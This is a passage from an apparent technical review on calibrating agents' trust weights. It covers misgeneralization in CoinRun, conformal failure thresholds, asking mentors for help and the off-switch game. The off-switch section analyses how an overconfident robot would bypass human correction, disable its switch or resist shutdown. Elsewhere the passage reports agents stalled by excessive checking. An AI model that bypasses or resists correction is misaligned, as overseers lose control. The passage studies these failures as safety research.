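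To find out whether a trust function was trained on too few failures or the wrong kind, a designer can keep the policy fixed and retrain the function twice. One version gets extra failures from the training levels, and the other gets the same number from levels the policy wasn't trained on. If both versions rank actions better on other new levels, the original function had too few failures, but if only the second does, it had the wrong kind.

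Another approach is to learn from successes alone. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions, because failed attempts can be scarce, expensive or unsafe to collect. The method gives every step of the successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the list from the robot policy's internal features. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a situation it has seen *n* times is the average of the *n* lists. The squared size of that average is about 1/*n* per entry, so a situation seen once scores about 1 and one seen 100 times scores about 0.01.

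The network also takes the step number as input, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but may signal a problem after one. A high score means the robot has little successful experience of that situation at that stage. Huang and colleagues assume that more such experience means a better chance of success, which is reasonable for a robot trained to imitate the same demonstrations. In a new room, however, the score may rise whether or not the robot can do the task.

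### Shared blind spots

A policy's network can discard information that does not affect the training reward, and a trust function that takes the network's features as input then cannot use that information. Trinh and colleagues give this as the reason their gates failed to respond to the coin in CoinRun.

Results from other CoinRun experiments differ on whether such a blind spot is total. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent earned almost the same reward on levels with a moved coin whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably reached the coin only by accident. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed moved coins less often than a policy that could not see them would have. The coin apparently influenced that agent somewhat, even though it had always been at the end of the level in training.

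A designer can test whether the policy's features leave out important information by training two trust functions on the same labelled episodes, one using those features and the other using raw images. If only the second detects failures on new levels, the features probably do leave something out. The episodes must include the relevant variation, such as coins in different places, or neither function will learn to use it.

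### Appearance instead of structure

A trust function that reads images has more information, but much of it is irrelevant. If the agent happens to succeed more often in training rooms with blue walls, the function may learn to assign the agent more trust near blue walls. Critics that appear to memorise their training levels may use backgrounds in a similar way.

The feature an agent learns to follow can be arbitrary. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The same ambiguity would affect a trust function trained on those mazes, so it could easily give a high weight to every step towards the gem.

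The appropriate test varies paint and layout separately:

| | Familiar paint | New paint |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar layout** | Baseline | Does trust fall although success does not? |
| **New layout** | Does success fall although trust does not? | Combined effect |

A yes in the top right cell suggests that the agent distrusts the maze because of its appearance, and a yes in the bottom left cell suggests that it trusts too much because it ignores structure. Trust has to be compared with the agent's actual success, because a changed appearance can also confuse the policy. The altered mazes in the LucidWM study roughly covered these two cells, but the study did not measure how often the agent's actions succeeded in each.

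### When the success rate changes

Trust weights can become wrong even if the mechanism detects the same signs of trouble as before. Suppose a state can look either confident or doubtful to the trust function. The state looks confident in 90% of successes and 30% of failures, both in training and in new layouts, but the share of actions that succeed falls from 95% in training to 50% in the new layouts. The table shows the results for 1,000 actions.

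| | Training layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident-looking: successes, failures | 855, 15 | 450, 150 |
| Chance of success if confident-looking | 98% | 75% |
| Doubtful-looking: successes, failures | 95, 35 | 50, 350 |
| Chance of success if doubtful-looking | 73% | 12.5% |

A function that learned its weights perfectly in training outputs 0.98 and 0.73. Both are above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent relies on all 1,000 actions in the new layouts, including the 500 that fail. With weights of 0.75 and 0.125, it would reject 400 actions, 350 of which would have failed. It would still make 150 errors of overtrust and 50 of distrust.

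The AUROC is 0.80 in both kinds of layout, so discrimination is unaffected. The correction is simple if the designer knows the new success rate. In training, the odds of success were 19 to 1 overall and 57 to 1 for a confident-looking state, so such a state tripled the odds. In the new layouts the overall odds are 1 to 1, so the corrected odds for a confident-looking state are 3 to 1, a 75% chance of success.

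The new success rate can be estimated without observing any outcomes. The share of confident-looking states falls from 87% in training to 60% in the new layouts. If *p* is the new success rate, then 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.6, so *p* = 0.5.

Both calculations depend on successes and failures looking the same as they did in training. In the CoinRun help study, the agent appeared unsure roughly as often on the test levels as in training, even though it was now missing the coin, so the estimate would have shown almost no drop in success.

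To test whether the success rate alone explains the failure, a designer can measure that rate on some of the new levels, correct the weights and check them on the rest. If the corrected weights are calibrated, the designer doesn't need to look for another cause.

### Why the best policy in training can be too certain

An agent has reason to be less certain in new levels, even if they come from the same generator as the training levels. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or use a hand-drawn map of where the otters are. With enough practice it can read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it can read only 80% of new maps, peeking would work better in new zoos.

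The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes everything it needs to know about the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), some relevant information is hidden. The zoo is an ordinary MDP because the map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues show that this uncertainty has the same effect as hidden information, and they call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP.

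To construct it, they consider every environment *M* that is consistent with the training data *D* and give each a probability, P(*M* | *D*). At the start of an episode, a random draw selects one of these environments, which then stays fixed. The agent observes its state but not which environment it is in. A policy's expected return on new levels is then its average over the possibilities:

expected return = Σ P(*M* | *D*) × return in *M*

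This equation is exact if the prior behind P(*M* | *D*) matches how environments really arise, which is hard to ensure in practice.

Standard training finds a policy for only one of these environments, the one defined by the training levels. An MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state and needs no memory. In the epistemic POMDP, the best policy generally does use memory, because events during an episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. It may also take an action that is not the best in any of the possible environments. Peeking is one such action, because in every zoo a robot that read the map correctly would do better than one that peeked.

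Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. When a standard DQN agent guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated that guess at every later step. Two variants performed identically in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels in order of confidence.

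Suppose the training data makes three labels 70%, 20% and 10% likely for a new picture. The table compares four strategies.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | None on 70% of such pictures, but every guess on the other 30% |
| Guess at random with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% | 2 |
| Guess at random with probabilities of 52%, 28% and 20% | 1.56 |
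| Try the labels in order of likelihood | 0.4 |

The third row uses a result from Ghosh and colleagues that the best strategy without memory picks each label in proportion to the square root of its probability of being right. Here, that strategy picks the most likely label 52% of the time, although that label has a 70% chance of being right. A policy's probabilities can therefore be good for choosing actions without being calibrated, which is a problem for gates that treat them as trust weights.

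The best amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is, so adding the same amount everywhere is not a reliable fix. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an agent should move decisively through mazes like those in training and explore at random in others. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these to sum to 1. If three policies give "left" 90% and the fourth gives "right" 90%, the combined policy gives each 50%, whereas an average would give "left" 70%.

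With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and about the same on a fourth. The difference was clearest in Maze with only 50 training levels, where PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty scored between PPO and LEEP, so having several policies explains only part of the gain.

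These Procgen results are scores, so they do not show that LEEP's uncertainty was calibrated. Resampling also cannot add variety that the levels lack. If the coin is always on the right, it is on the right in all four selections, and the four policies may all make the same mistake.

### How many levels, and how varied

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, reports that agents can learn a near-optimal policy for all the game's levels given enough training levels and time. In that version, the coin is always at the far right. Shah and colleagues had almost 100 million levels available for training, and their agent still ignored the coin when they moved it. Training on more levels helps the agent cope with new obstacles, but not with a feature that is the same in every level.

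Agents generalised much better when the coin's position varied even slightly during training. Shah and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, and these agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels also greatly improved generalisation.

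The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The situations an agent meets in training need to vary, as well as the layouts. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, so monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. A trust function trained on the short episodes would have had few examples of grids where the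 agent had already destroyed all the monsters.

None of these experiments measured trust weights, but varied levels should help a trust mechanism in two ways. When the coin's position varies, representing it helps the policy earn reward, which should reduce the blind spot. The training success rate should also be closer to the rate in new levels. The main difficulty, as Shah and colleagues point out, is anticipating every kind of variation that will matter.

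### Calibrating on held-out levels

A designer with 500 levels could train the policy on 400 and fit the trust function on the other 100. The policy cannot have memorised those 100, so it should fail there more often, and in ways more like its failures in new levels. If the agent succeeds in 95% of training episodes but only 50% of held-out ones, it would take about 200 held-out episodes to collect 100 failures, compared with about 2,000 on the training levels.

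Setting levels aside for the trust function leaves the policy fewer to learn from. Retraining the policy on all 500 levels afterwards would fix this, but the trust function would then be applied to a different policy from the one it was fitted to. The number of levels matters more than the number of episodes, because 40 attempts at each of five levels provide information about only five layouts.

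Held-out calibration relies on the new levels resembling the held-out ones. This is reasonable when the same generator produces both, but calibration can't reveal the effect of features the generator never varies. If the coin is on the right in all 500 levels, the agent will do well on the held-out levels, and the trust function will learn to trust the agent.

### Recalibrating after deployment

If the new conditions are too different, the designer can refit the weights after the agent has been tried there. Huang and colleagues do this with Platt scaling, which converts a raw score into a probability using two adjustable numbers:

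trust = 1 / (1 + e^(α*u* − β))

Here *u* summarises how unfamiliar the attempt has looked so far. Changing β multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every action, as the correction for a new success rate does. In the worked example, β would fall by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.94. Huang and colleagues don't allow α to be negative, so recalibration can't reverse the ranking. It can correct the overall level of trust, but it can't fix a score that ranks actions wrongly.

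Huang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and on two harder versions that change features such as objects, layouts, cameras and lighting. One robot policy succeeded on 78% of attempts in the standard tasks and on 50% and 34% in the harder versions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.03 in both harder versions, but the weights α and β had first been refitted on labelled attempts from each. The results show that the score can be recalibrated under these changes, but they don't show whether weights learned in the standard tasks would have remained correct.

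A low ECE after recalibration is also easy to achieve. With a second robot policy on the standard tasks, always predicting the average success rate gave an ECE of 0.017, better than VLAConf's 0.062. But this constant prediction had an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.876 for VLAConf. The main comparison on the harder versions doesn't include AUROC, but the Brier scores for the first policy are low, at 0.045 and 0.033, whereas always predicting the average success rate would score about 0.25 and 0.22. The confidence score is therefore informative there, though some of that information may be about which kinds of change make the robot fail rather than which individual attempts will fail.

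Outcome labels are harder to collect once a gate is in use, because rejected actions never run. Recalibration can then correct overtrust but leave distrust in place. Where it is safe, letting a small random share of rejected actions run would supply the missing labels.

An agent that observes its own rewards doesn't necessarily use them to adjust its trust. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they paired it with a partner that always chose a wrong order, it kept following and losing points, although its input included its past rewards. A designer who wants an agent to revise its trust during an episode probably has to train it on some episodes in which its initial trust is wrong.

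### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a guaranteed error rate and leaves the trust weights unchanged. Suppose a detector gives each moment of a robot's attempt a failure score. The designer collects 99 successful attempts, notes the highest score in each, and sets the alarm to trigger above the 90th-lowest of these values. A new successful attempt then has at most a 10% chance of triggering the alarm. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but the new attempt must come from the same source as the other 99.

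This guarantee limits false alarms, which are a form of distrust, but it doesn't limit missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing about 90% of failures. A designer can instead limit overtrust by setting the threshold from failed attempts, but these are scarce. Limiting missed failures to 10% requires at least nine failed attempts, and limiting them to 1% requires at least 99.

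A new layout breaks the main assumption. If the detector scores successful attempts there as more unusual than those in the calibration set, the false alarm rate can be far above 10%. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful attempts at three robot tasks to set a threshold that varies over the course of an attempt. It then tests the detector on 350 attempts at seven other tasks. *SAFE* (2025) also uses conformal thresholds and tests its detector on tasks absent from the training data. Such tests can show that a threshold works on those tasks, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover them.

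*SAFECAST* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by training and calibrating failure detectors on altered versions of robot tasks. This should help if the alterations resemble the changes the robot will meet. Training on varied levels depends on the same assumption.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar tasks

Language models are often tested on unfamiliar questions, though questions have no layout. *RL-ARC* (2026) compares its own method for training confidence with RLCR and with a reward for correctness alone, and reports each figure as an average over several sets of questions.

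| Training method | Brier score: familiar, unfamiliar questions | ECE: familiar, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.41, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.25, 0.28 | 0.22, 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 0.23, 0.26 | 0.18, 0.16 |

For both calibration methods, ECE was slightly lower on unfamiliar questions, but the Brier score was higher. Someone who looked only at ECE would conclude that the confidence had transferred without loss. The higher Brier score could mean that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well, or just that outcomes were harder to predict at the new success rate. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations.

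*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science questions, though its stated confidence still differed noticeably from its accuracy.

Hathidara's tests on held-out household tasks are closer to a test on new levels. But much of the gain in calibration came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, and that part would disappear first in an environment where the agent succeeds at a different rate.

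None of these experiments trains a trust function in some layouts, freezes it, and tests whether it still predicts success in other layouts with the same appearance, rules and goals. YRC-Bench comes close with its MiniGrid tasks, but its gates used confidence scores that were not trained to predict success.

### Separating a drop in skill from a drop in calibration

In a simulator, a designer could run such a test as follows:

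1. Train the policy on one set of levels, fit the trust function on a second set, then freeze both.
2. Run the agent on unseen levels from the same generator, on levels with rearranged walls, and on familiar layouts with new paint.
3. Let every proposed action run, including those below the threshold, and record its trust weight and outcome.
4. For each set of levels, report the success rate, the AUROC, and the Brier score next to that of a constant prediction.
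5. Correct the weights using the success rate on half of the new levels, and measure ECE on the other half.
6. Repeat the test with several training runs, and calculate margins of error by resampling whole levels, because steps within a level are not independent.

The correction in step 5 is essential because ECE alone can't separate the two kinds of loss. The table adds a second new layout to the earlier example. In this layout, the confident look no longer helps predict success, because it occurs in 60% of successes and 60% of failures.

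| | Training layouts | New layouts, signs still valid | New layouts, signs meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ECE with the original weights | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ECE after correcting for the success rate | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Skill drops by the same amount in both new layouts, and the ECE before correction is also the same. In the middle column, the policy is worse but the trust function still detects its mistakes, so correcting the trust function with a single number restores calibration. In the last column, the trust function has failed too. Replacing its weights with a constant 0.5 would bring ECE to zero without making the trust function more useful.

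AUROC can also be misleading when the new levels include both very easy and impossible ones, because a function that recognises only a level's difficulty can get a high AUROC without detecting any mistakes within a level. Comparing successes and failures from the same level removes this effect, as in Hathidara's comparisons within tasks. The designer can also group levels by success rate, estimated from separate runs, and compare familiar and new layouts within each group. If AUROC is still lower in the new layouts, the drop in skill can't fully explain the difference.

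## The safety costs of overtrust and distrust

A miscalibrated trust weight does harm only if it changes what the agent does. If an agent can call for help, the level of trust it should require before acting alone depends on how bad a mistake would be and how burdensome it is to get help.

### When an agent should act alone

Suppose a mistake costs *C*, a request for help costs *c*, and help always works. If an action has probability *p* of succeeding, acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and asking costs *c*. Acting alone is cheaper when

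*p* > 1 − *c*/*C*

With *C* = 20 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.95. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.98 to an action whose true chance of success is 0.75, as in the earlier example of new layouts with a lower success rate. The agent acts alone, with an expected loss of 5 instead of the 1 it would lose by asking for help. If it gives a weight of 0.90 to an action whose true chance of success is 0.99, it asks for help and loses 1, whereas acting alone would have an expected loss of 0.2.

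Overtrust therefore wastes 4 in the first case, and distrust wastes 0.8 in the second. Under these assumptions, a needless request can waste at most 1, the penalty for making it, whereas a missing request can waste up to 19. This is the best argument for treating distrust as the safer error. But the argument only compares single decisions, and five needless requests like the one in the second case waste as much as the missing request in the first.

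Many calibration errors do little or no harm. A weight of 0.60 for an action with a 90% chance of success is badly wrong, but the agent should ask for help either way. A weight of 0.96 for an action with a 94% chance leads to the wrong decision but loses only 0.2, because acting and asking for help are almost equally good near the threshold. Large errors that cross the threshold do the most harm, and expected calibration error does not separate them from the rest.

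### Fallible and scarce help

If help works only with probability *h*, asking costs *c* + (1 − *h*) × *C*, and the agent should act alone when

*p* > *h* − *c*/*C*

The table shows how the threshold changes.

| Situation | Cost of a mistake | Cost of help | Chance that help works | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20 | 1 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Fallible helper | 20 | 1 | 90% | 0.85 |
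| Poor helper | 20 | 1 | 60% | 0.55 |
| Scarce helper | 20 | 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Ruinous mistake | 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.9999 |
| Ruinous mistake, fallible helper | 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 0.9899 |

An agent that keeps the basic threshold of 0.95 with the poor helper will hand over an action that has a 90% chance of success. The average loss is then 9, compared with 2 if the agent had acted alone. This distrust adds 7 to the average loss, more than the overtrust added in the first example. The relevant *h* is the helper's success rate on the cases the agent sends, which are likely to be harder than average.

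Each request to the scarce helper carries a penalty of only 1, but the helper has too little time to answer them all. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 100 have a 50% chance of success and 900 have a 90% chance. With a threshold of 0.95, it asks for help with all of them, but the helper can answer only 50 requests. If the helper picks 50 at random and the agent acts alone on the rest, the help prevents about 7 mistakes. If the helper answers only requests about the harder actions, the help prevents 25.

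If the agent uses an answer on an easy action, it has one fewer for the hard actions, where an answer would have saved 10 on average. Each request therefore counts as a loss of 10, which lowers the threshold to 0.50. To use scarce help well, the agent mainly needs discrimination, because it only has to rank the hard actions below the easy ones.

In the last two rows, the stakes are so high that the loss from making a request hardly matters, and the rule is in effect that whoever is more likely to be right should act. High stakes therefore favour distrust only if the fallback is more reliable than the agent.

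### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The cost rule averages over many decisions, so it treats a rare disaster as a large loss that later successes can offset. After an irreversible mistake, there may be no later successes. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of avoiding disaster, has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster in all of them. Raising that to 99% requires a chance of about 99.9999% per decision. Confirming that a trust weight is accurate at that level would take roughly three million trials without a failure.

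*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what an agent can guarantee when it can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. The aim is for the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

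Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and picks the right action for each one independently, so advice about one section is useless in the others.

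To see how small risks add up, suppose there are 10,000 sections, 1,000 requests and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. At least 9,000 sections never get a request, and the agent can only guess in those. It will guess wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result needs three main assumptions:

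- **A suitable mentor.** The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every request. The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well.
- **Local generalisation.** Using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds only a small risk, which is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- **A learnable policy.** The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn by standard measures. For some sets, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a small region.

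The agent that achieves the guarantee asks the mentor for help in two ways. It asks at random times and uses the answers to shift weight towards the policies that agree with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. These random requests can correct an agent that is confidently wrong in familiar situations. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

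In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. To show why such an agent needs a mentor, they describe a choice between two untried actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help or prior knowledge cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt.

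These guarantees can take a very long time to become useful. In the follow-up's result on avoiding catastrophe, the upper limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A real agent could need much less help than the limit allows, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

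Local generalisation also depends on how the agent measures distance. Moving the coin in CoinRun can reverse the right action but changes only a few pixels, so an agent that compared raw images would treat the new level as familiar. For the guarantee to hold, the measure would have to put the two levels far apart. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations is far from trivial, and the theory assumes a suitable detector.

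### How overtrust disables several safeguards at once

A designer may use one trust weight to decide, for example, when to ask for help, when to veto an action and how far to rely on an imagined future. If that weight is too high, all the safeguards fail together. Suppose requests for help and vetoes each catch 90% of mistakes. If their failures are independent, 1 mistake in 100 gets past both, but this rises to 1 in 10 if both depend on the same weight and miss the same mistakes.

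The first mistake can also make later ones more likely. A robot that confidently takes a wrong turn arrives in a part of the building it does not know, where its next choices are worse. If its trust stays high, nobody intervenes while the mistake is still easy to fix, and by the time its trust falls, help may come too late. This usually happened in CoinRun, where the agent asked for help mostly after it had passed the coin.

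A human supervisor can still stop or overrule the agent without being asked, but an overconfident agent may have a reason to prevent this.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to the human. It can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to achieve the best outcome for the human.

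Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The table shows the robot's expected value for each choice, given the probability it assigns to the action being good. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act directly | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
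| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

With a perfect human, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human stops only bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and show that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the first row, the advantage of waiting is 4, which is the loss the robot expects from bad actions if it acts directly.

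The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, so a small rate of human error can reverse it. A robot that is 99% sure prefers to bypass this fallible human. If the true chance is 80%, it gets 4.0 on average instead of 7.4. The robot still aims to do what is best for the human, but overtrust leads it to conclude that human correction would do more harm than good.

Too much doubt also makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that the game's value to the human was highest when this uncertainty matched the evidence. Making the robot more uncertain gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that always waits for permission still has to propose actions, and it will propose poor ones if it has learned too little about what the human wants.

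Critics have questioned whether the reason to defer would last. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that once a robot has learned all it can about what people want, it has no uncertainty left for their correction to resolve. In the mathematics of the game, the advantage of waiting does fall to zero as uncertainty disappears. This matters less if the robot has learned the right values by then, but a robot certain of the wrong ones would resist correction just as firmly.

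In 2017, Ryan Carey constructed examples in which designers' errors in specifying a robot's possible goals remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot can consider only the goals its designers included. If the true goal is not among them, the robot may interpret a person's attempt to stop it as a mistake.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) changes the model so that "Nature" moves first and draws the action's value from a probability distribution. The human sees the value, but the robot knows only the distribution. The source of the robot's distribution matters a great deal, because one learned in a narrow set of environments may be wrong in the same ways as learned trust weights.

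Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

The uncertainty in the game is about what the human wants, while most trust weights are about whether an action will work. The same arithmetic applies to both only if the human can recognise a bad action in time. A person watching a robot may know that it should not drop a glass but not be able to tell that its grip is about to fail.

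### Paralysis, ignored requests and unsafe fallbacks

Distrust can stop an agent from acting at all. In a game or a simulator, this may only waste time. Where waiting is dangerous, inaction can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

Some evidence of this comes from a related setting, in which language-model agents decided how far to trust one another. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put four agents in a game that they could escape only if one of them volunteered a correct four-part password. Each agent knew one part and could pay a coin to check another. A wrong password eliminated the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteered in a round, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

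Most models checked a reliable teammate much less over time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still made 5.7 checks per game, compared with 6.2 when it had no memory of earlier games. In the games where the scripted teammate sometimes failed, 99% of Flash's eliminations happened because nobody had volunteered. Combining the reported rates and causes of elimination gives a clearer comparison with GPT-5.1, which checked least:

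| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 84% | 44% |
| Eliminated for a wrong password | 5% | Under 1% |
| Eliminated because nobody volunteered | 11% | 56% |

Constant checking may have prevented a few wrong answers, but indecision did far more harm to the agents that checked constantly. However, the game was designed to penalise inaction, and indecision was the main cause of elimination for every model. Flash was also one of the two smaller models, so weaker ability could explain both its constant checking and its failure to decide. The study shows that distrust can be more dangerous than overtrust, but not how often this is the case.

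An agent that asks for help too often can also make its supervisor less reliable. Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms lead staff to respond slowly or not at all. Suppose a supervisor is right 99% of the time when answering 50 requests a day, but only 80% of the time when answering 1,000, because most of the answers become automatic approvals. With the costs used above, the average cost of asking about a difficult action rises from 1.2 at 50 requests a day to 5 at 1,000, so the needless requests make each necessary one cost about four times as much.

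Measuring how quickly real supervisors lose attention in this way would require experiments with people. The experiments on asking for help in CoinRun and YRC-Bench used simulated experts that never tired, so their results probably understate the harm from needless requests.

A fallback can also be unsafe in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the toddler is much less likely than the car to stop at the right time. Stopping may do almost no harm in a car park, but it could cause a crash in a fast lane. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 20, and stopping carries a penalty of 1 in the car park and 10 in the fast lane. The car should then keep driving when its trust weight is above 0.95 in the car park and above 0.50 in the fast lane, so a single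 threshold would be wrong in at least one of them.

Automatic fallbacks can also fail. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' simulated mazes, most collisions happened after the recovery policy had taken over, though perhaps too late to prevent them.

Theories of cautious learning often assume that doing nothing is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent without a mentor that can either carry out its task policy or abstain. The task can go arbitrarily badly, but abstaining always earns 0. Under these conditions, the agent can learn when to abstain, and its average loss from imperfect decisions approaches zero. The result does not apply to a car in a fast lane, where doing nothing also has consequences.

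### Learning which action is cautious

A designer who cannot say in advance which fallback is safe could let the agent work it out. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to Be Cautious*, using agents that learn in familiar situations and then have to act in unfamiliar ones without feedback.

Their method trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the reward of each action. The agent repeatedly samples *N* of the networks, finds the *k* that predict the worst results for its current policy, and improves the policy to raise the average reward those *k* predict. Suppose four networks predict rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for one action, and all four predict 0.25 for asking for help. The agent should act if it goes by the average prediction of 0.7, but ask for help if it goes by the worst prediction of 0.1.

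In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit, earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, but the agent sees only a numbered action and has to learn that its reward never varies. Guessing earns more on average than asking for help if the best guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters.

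An ordinary agent that trusted one network's predictions asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. The most cautious version, which used the worst of 20 predictions, asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters. It asked for help with fewer than 2% of new digits, and all versions named at least 96.9% of the digits correctly, so the caution did not spread much to familiar inputs. The letters it did not ask about, such as *o* and *s*, usually resembled digits.

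These high rates apply when the method prepares a policy for one picture at a time. When it prepared a single policy for a whole set of pictures, the same version asked on only 29% of the clothing pictures and at most 6% of the letters. Much of the caution disappears because the networks that predict worst across the whole set may not be the ones that predict worst on a particular picture.

Another task tests directly for unsafe fallbacks. A signal shows whether help is available. If it is, asking earns a reward of 0.05. If not, asking brings a penalty of about 1.22, the same as the worst wrong answer. The cautious agents asked often when help was available. When it was not, they never asked and instead chose answers with smaller penalties if wrong. They did better than agents following a fixed rule of asking whenever trust is low, who would have taken the worst available action when there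 was no help.

The agent needs enough experience to learn which option is safe. In a version of the first task with noisy rewards, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, and making the method more pessimistic no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks had seen too few examples for their predictions to agree that asking always earns about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, more pessimism again led the agent to ask more often.

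The last task was a simple driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, but in the test they could appear on it. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. Cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, although nobody had told them that slowing down was safe.

The experiments cannot show whether the benefits of the agent's caution outweighed its drawbacks, because the researchers defined no reward for the unfamiliar situations and judged the behaviour by inspection. Clothing pictures also have no correct digit, so asking is always the better choice, and an agent that distrusted everything unfamiliar would look ideal. The method assumes that the agent knows how its environment will respond to actions and is unsure only about rewards, but a robot in a new building would usually be unsure about both.

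### Is distrust the safe side?

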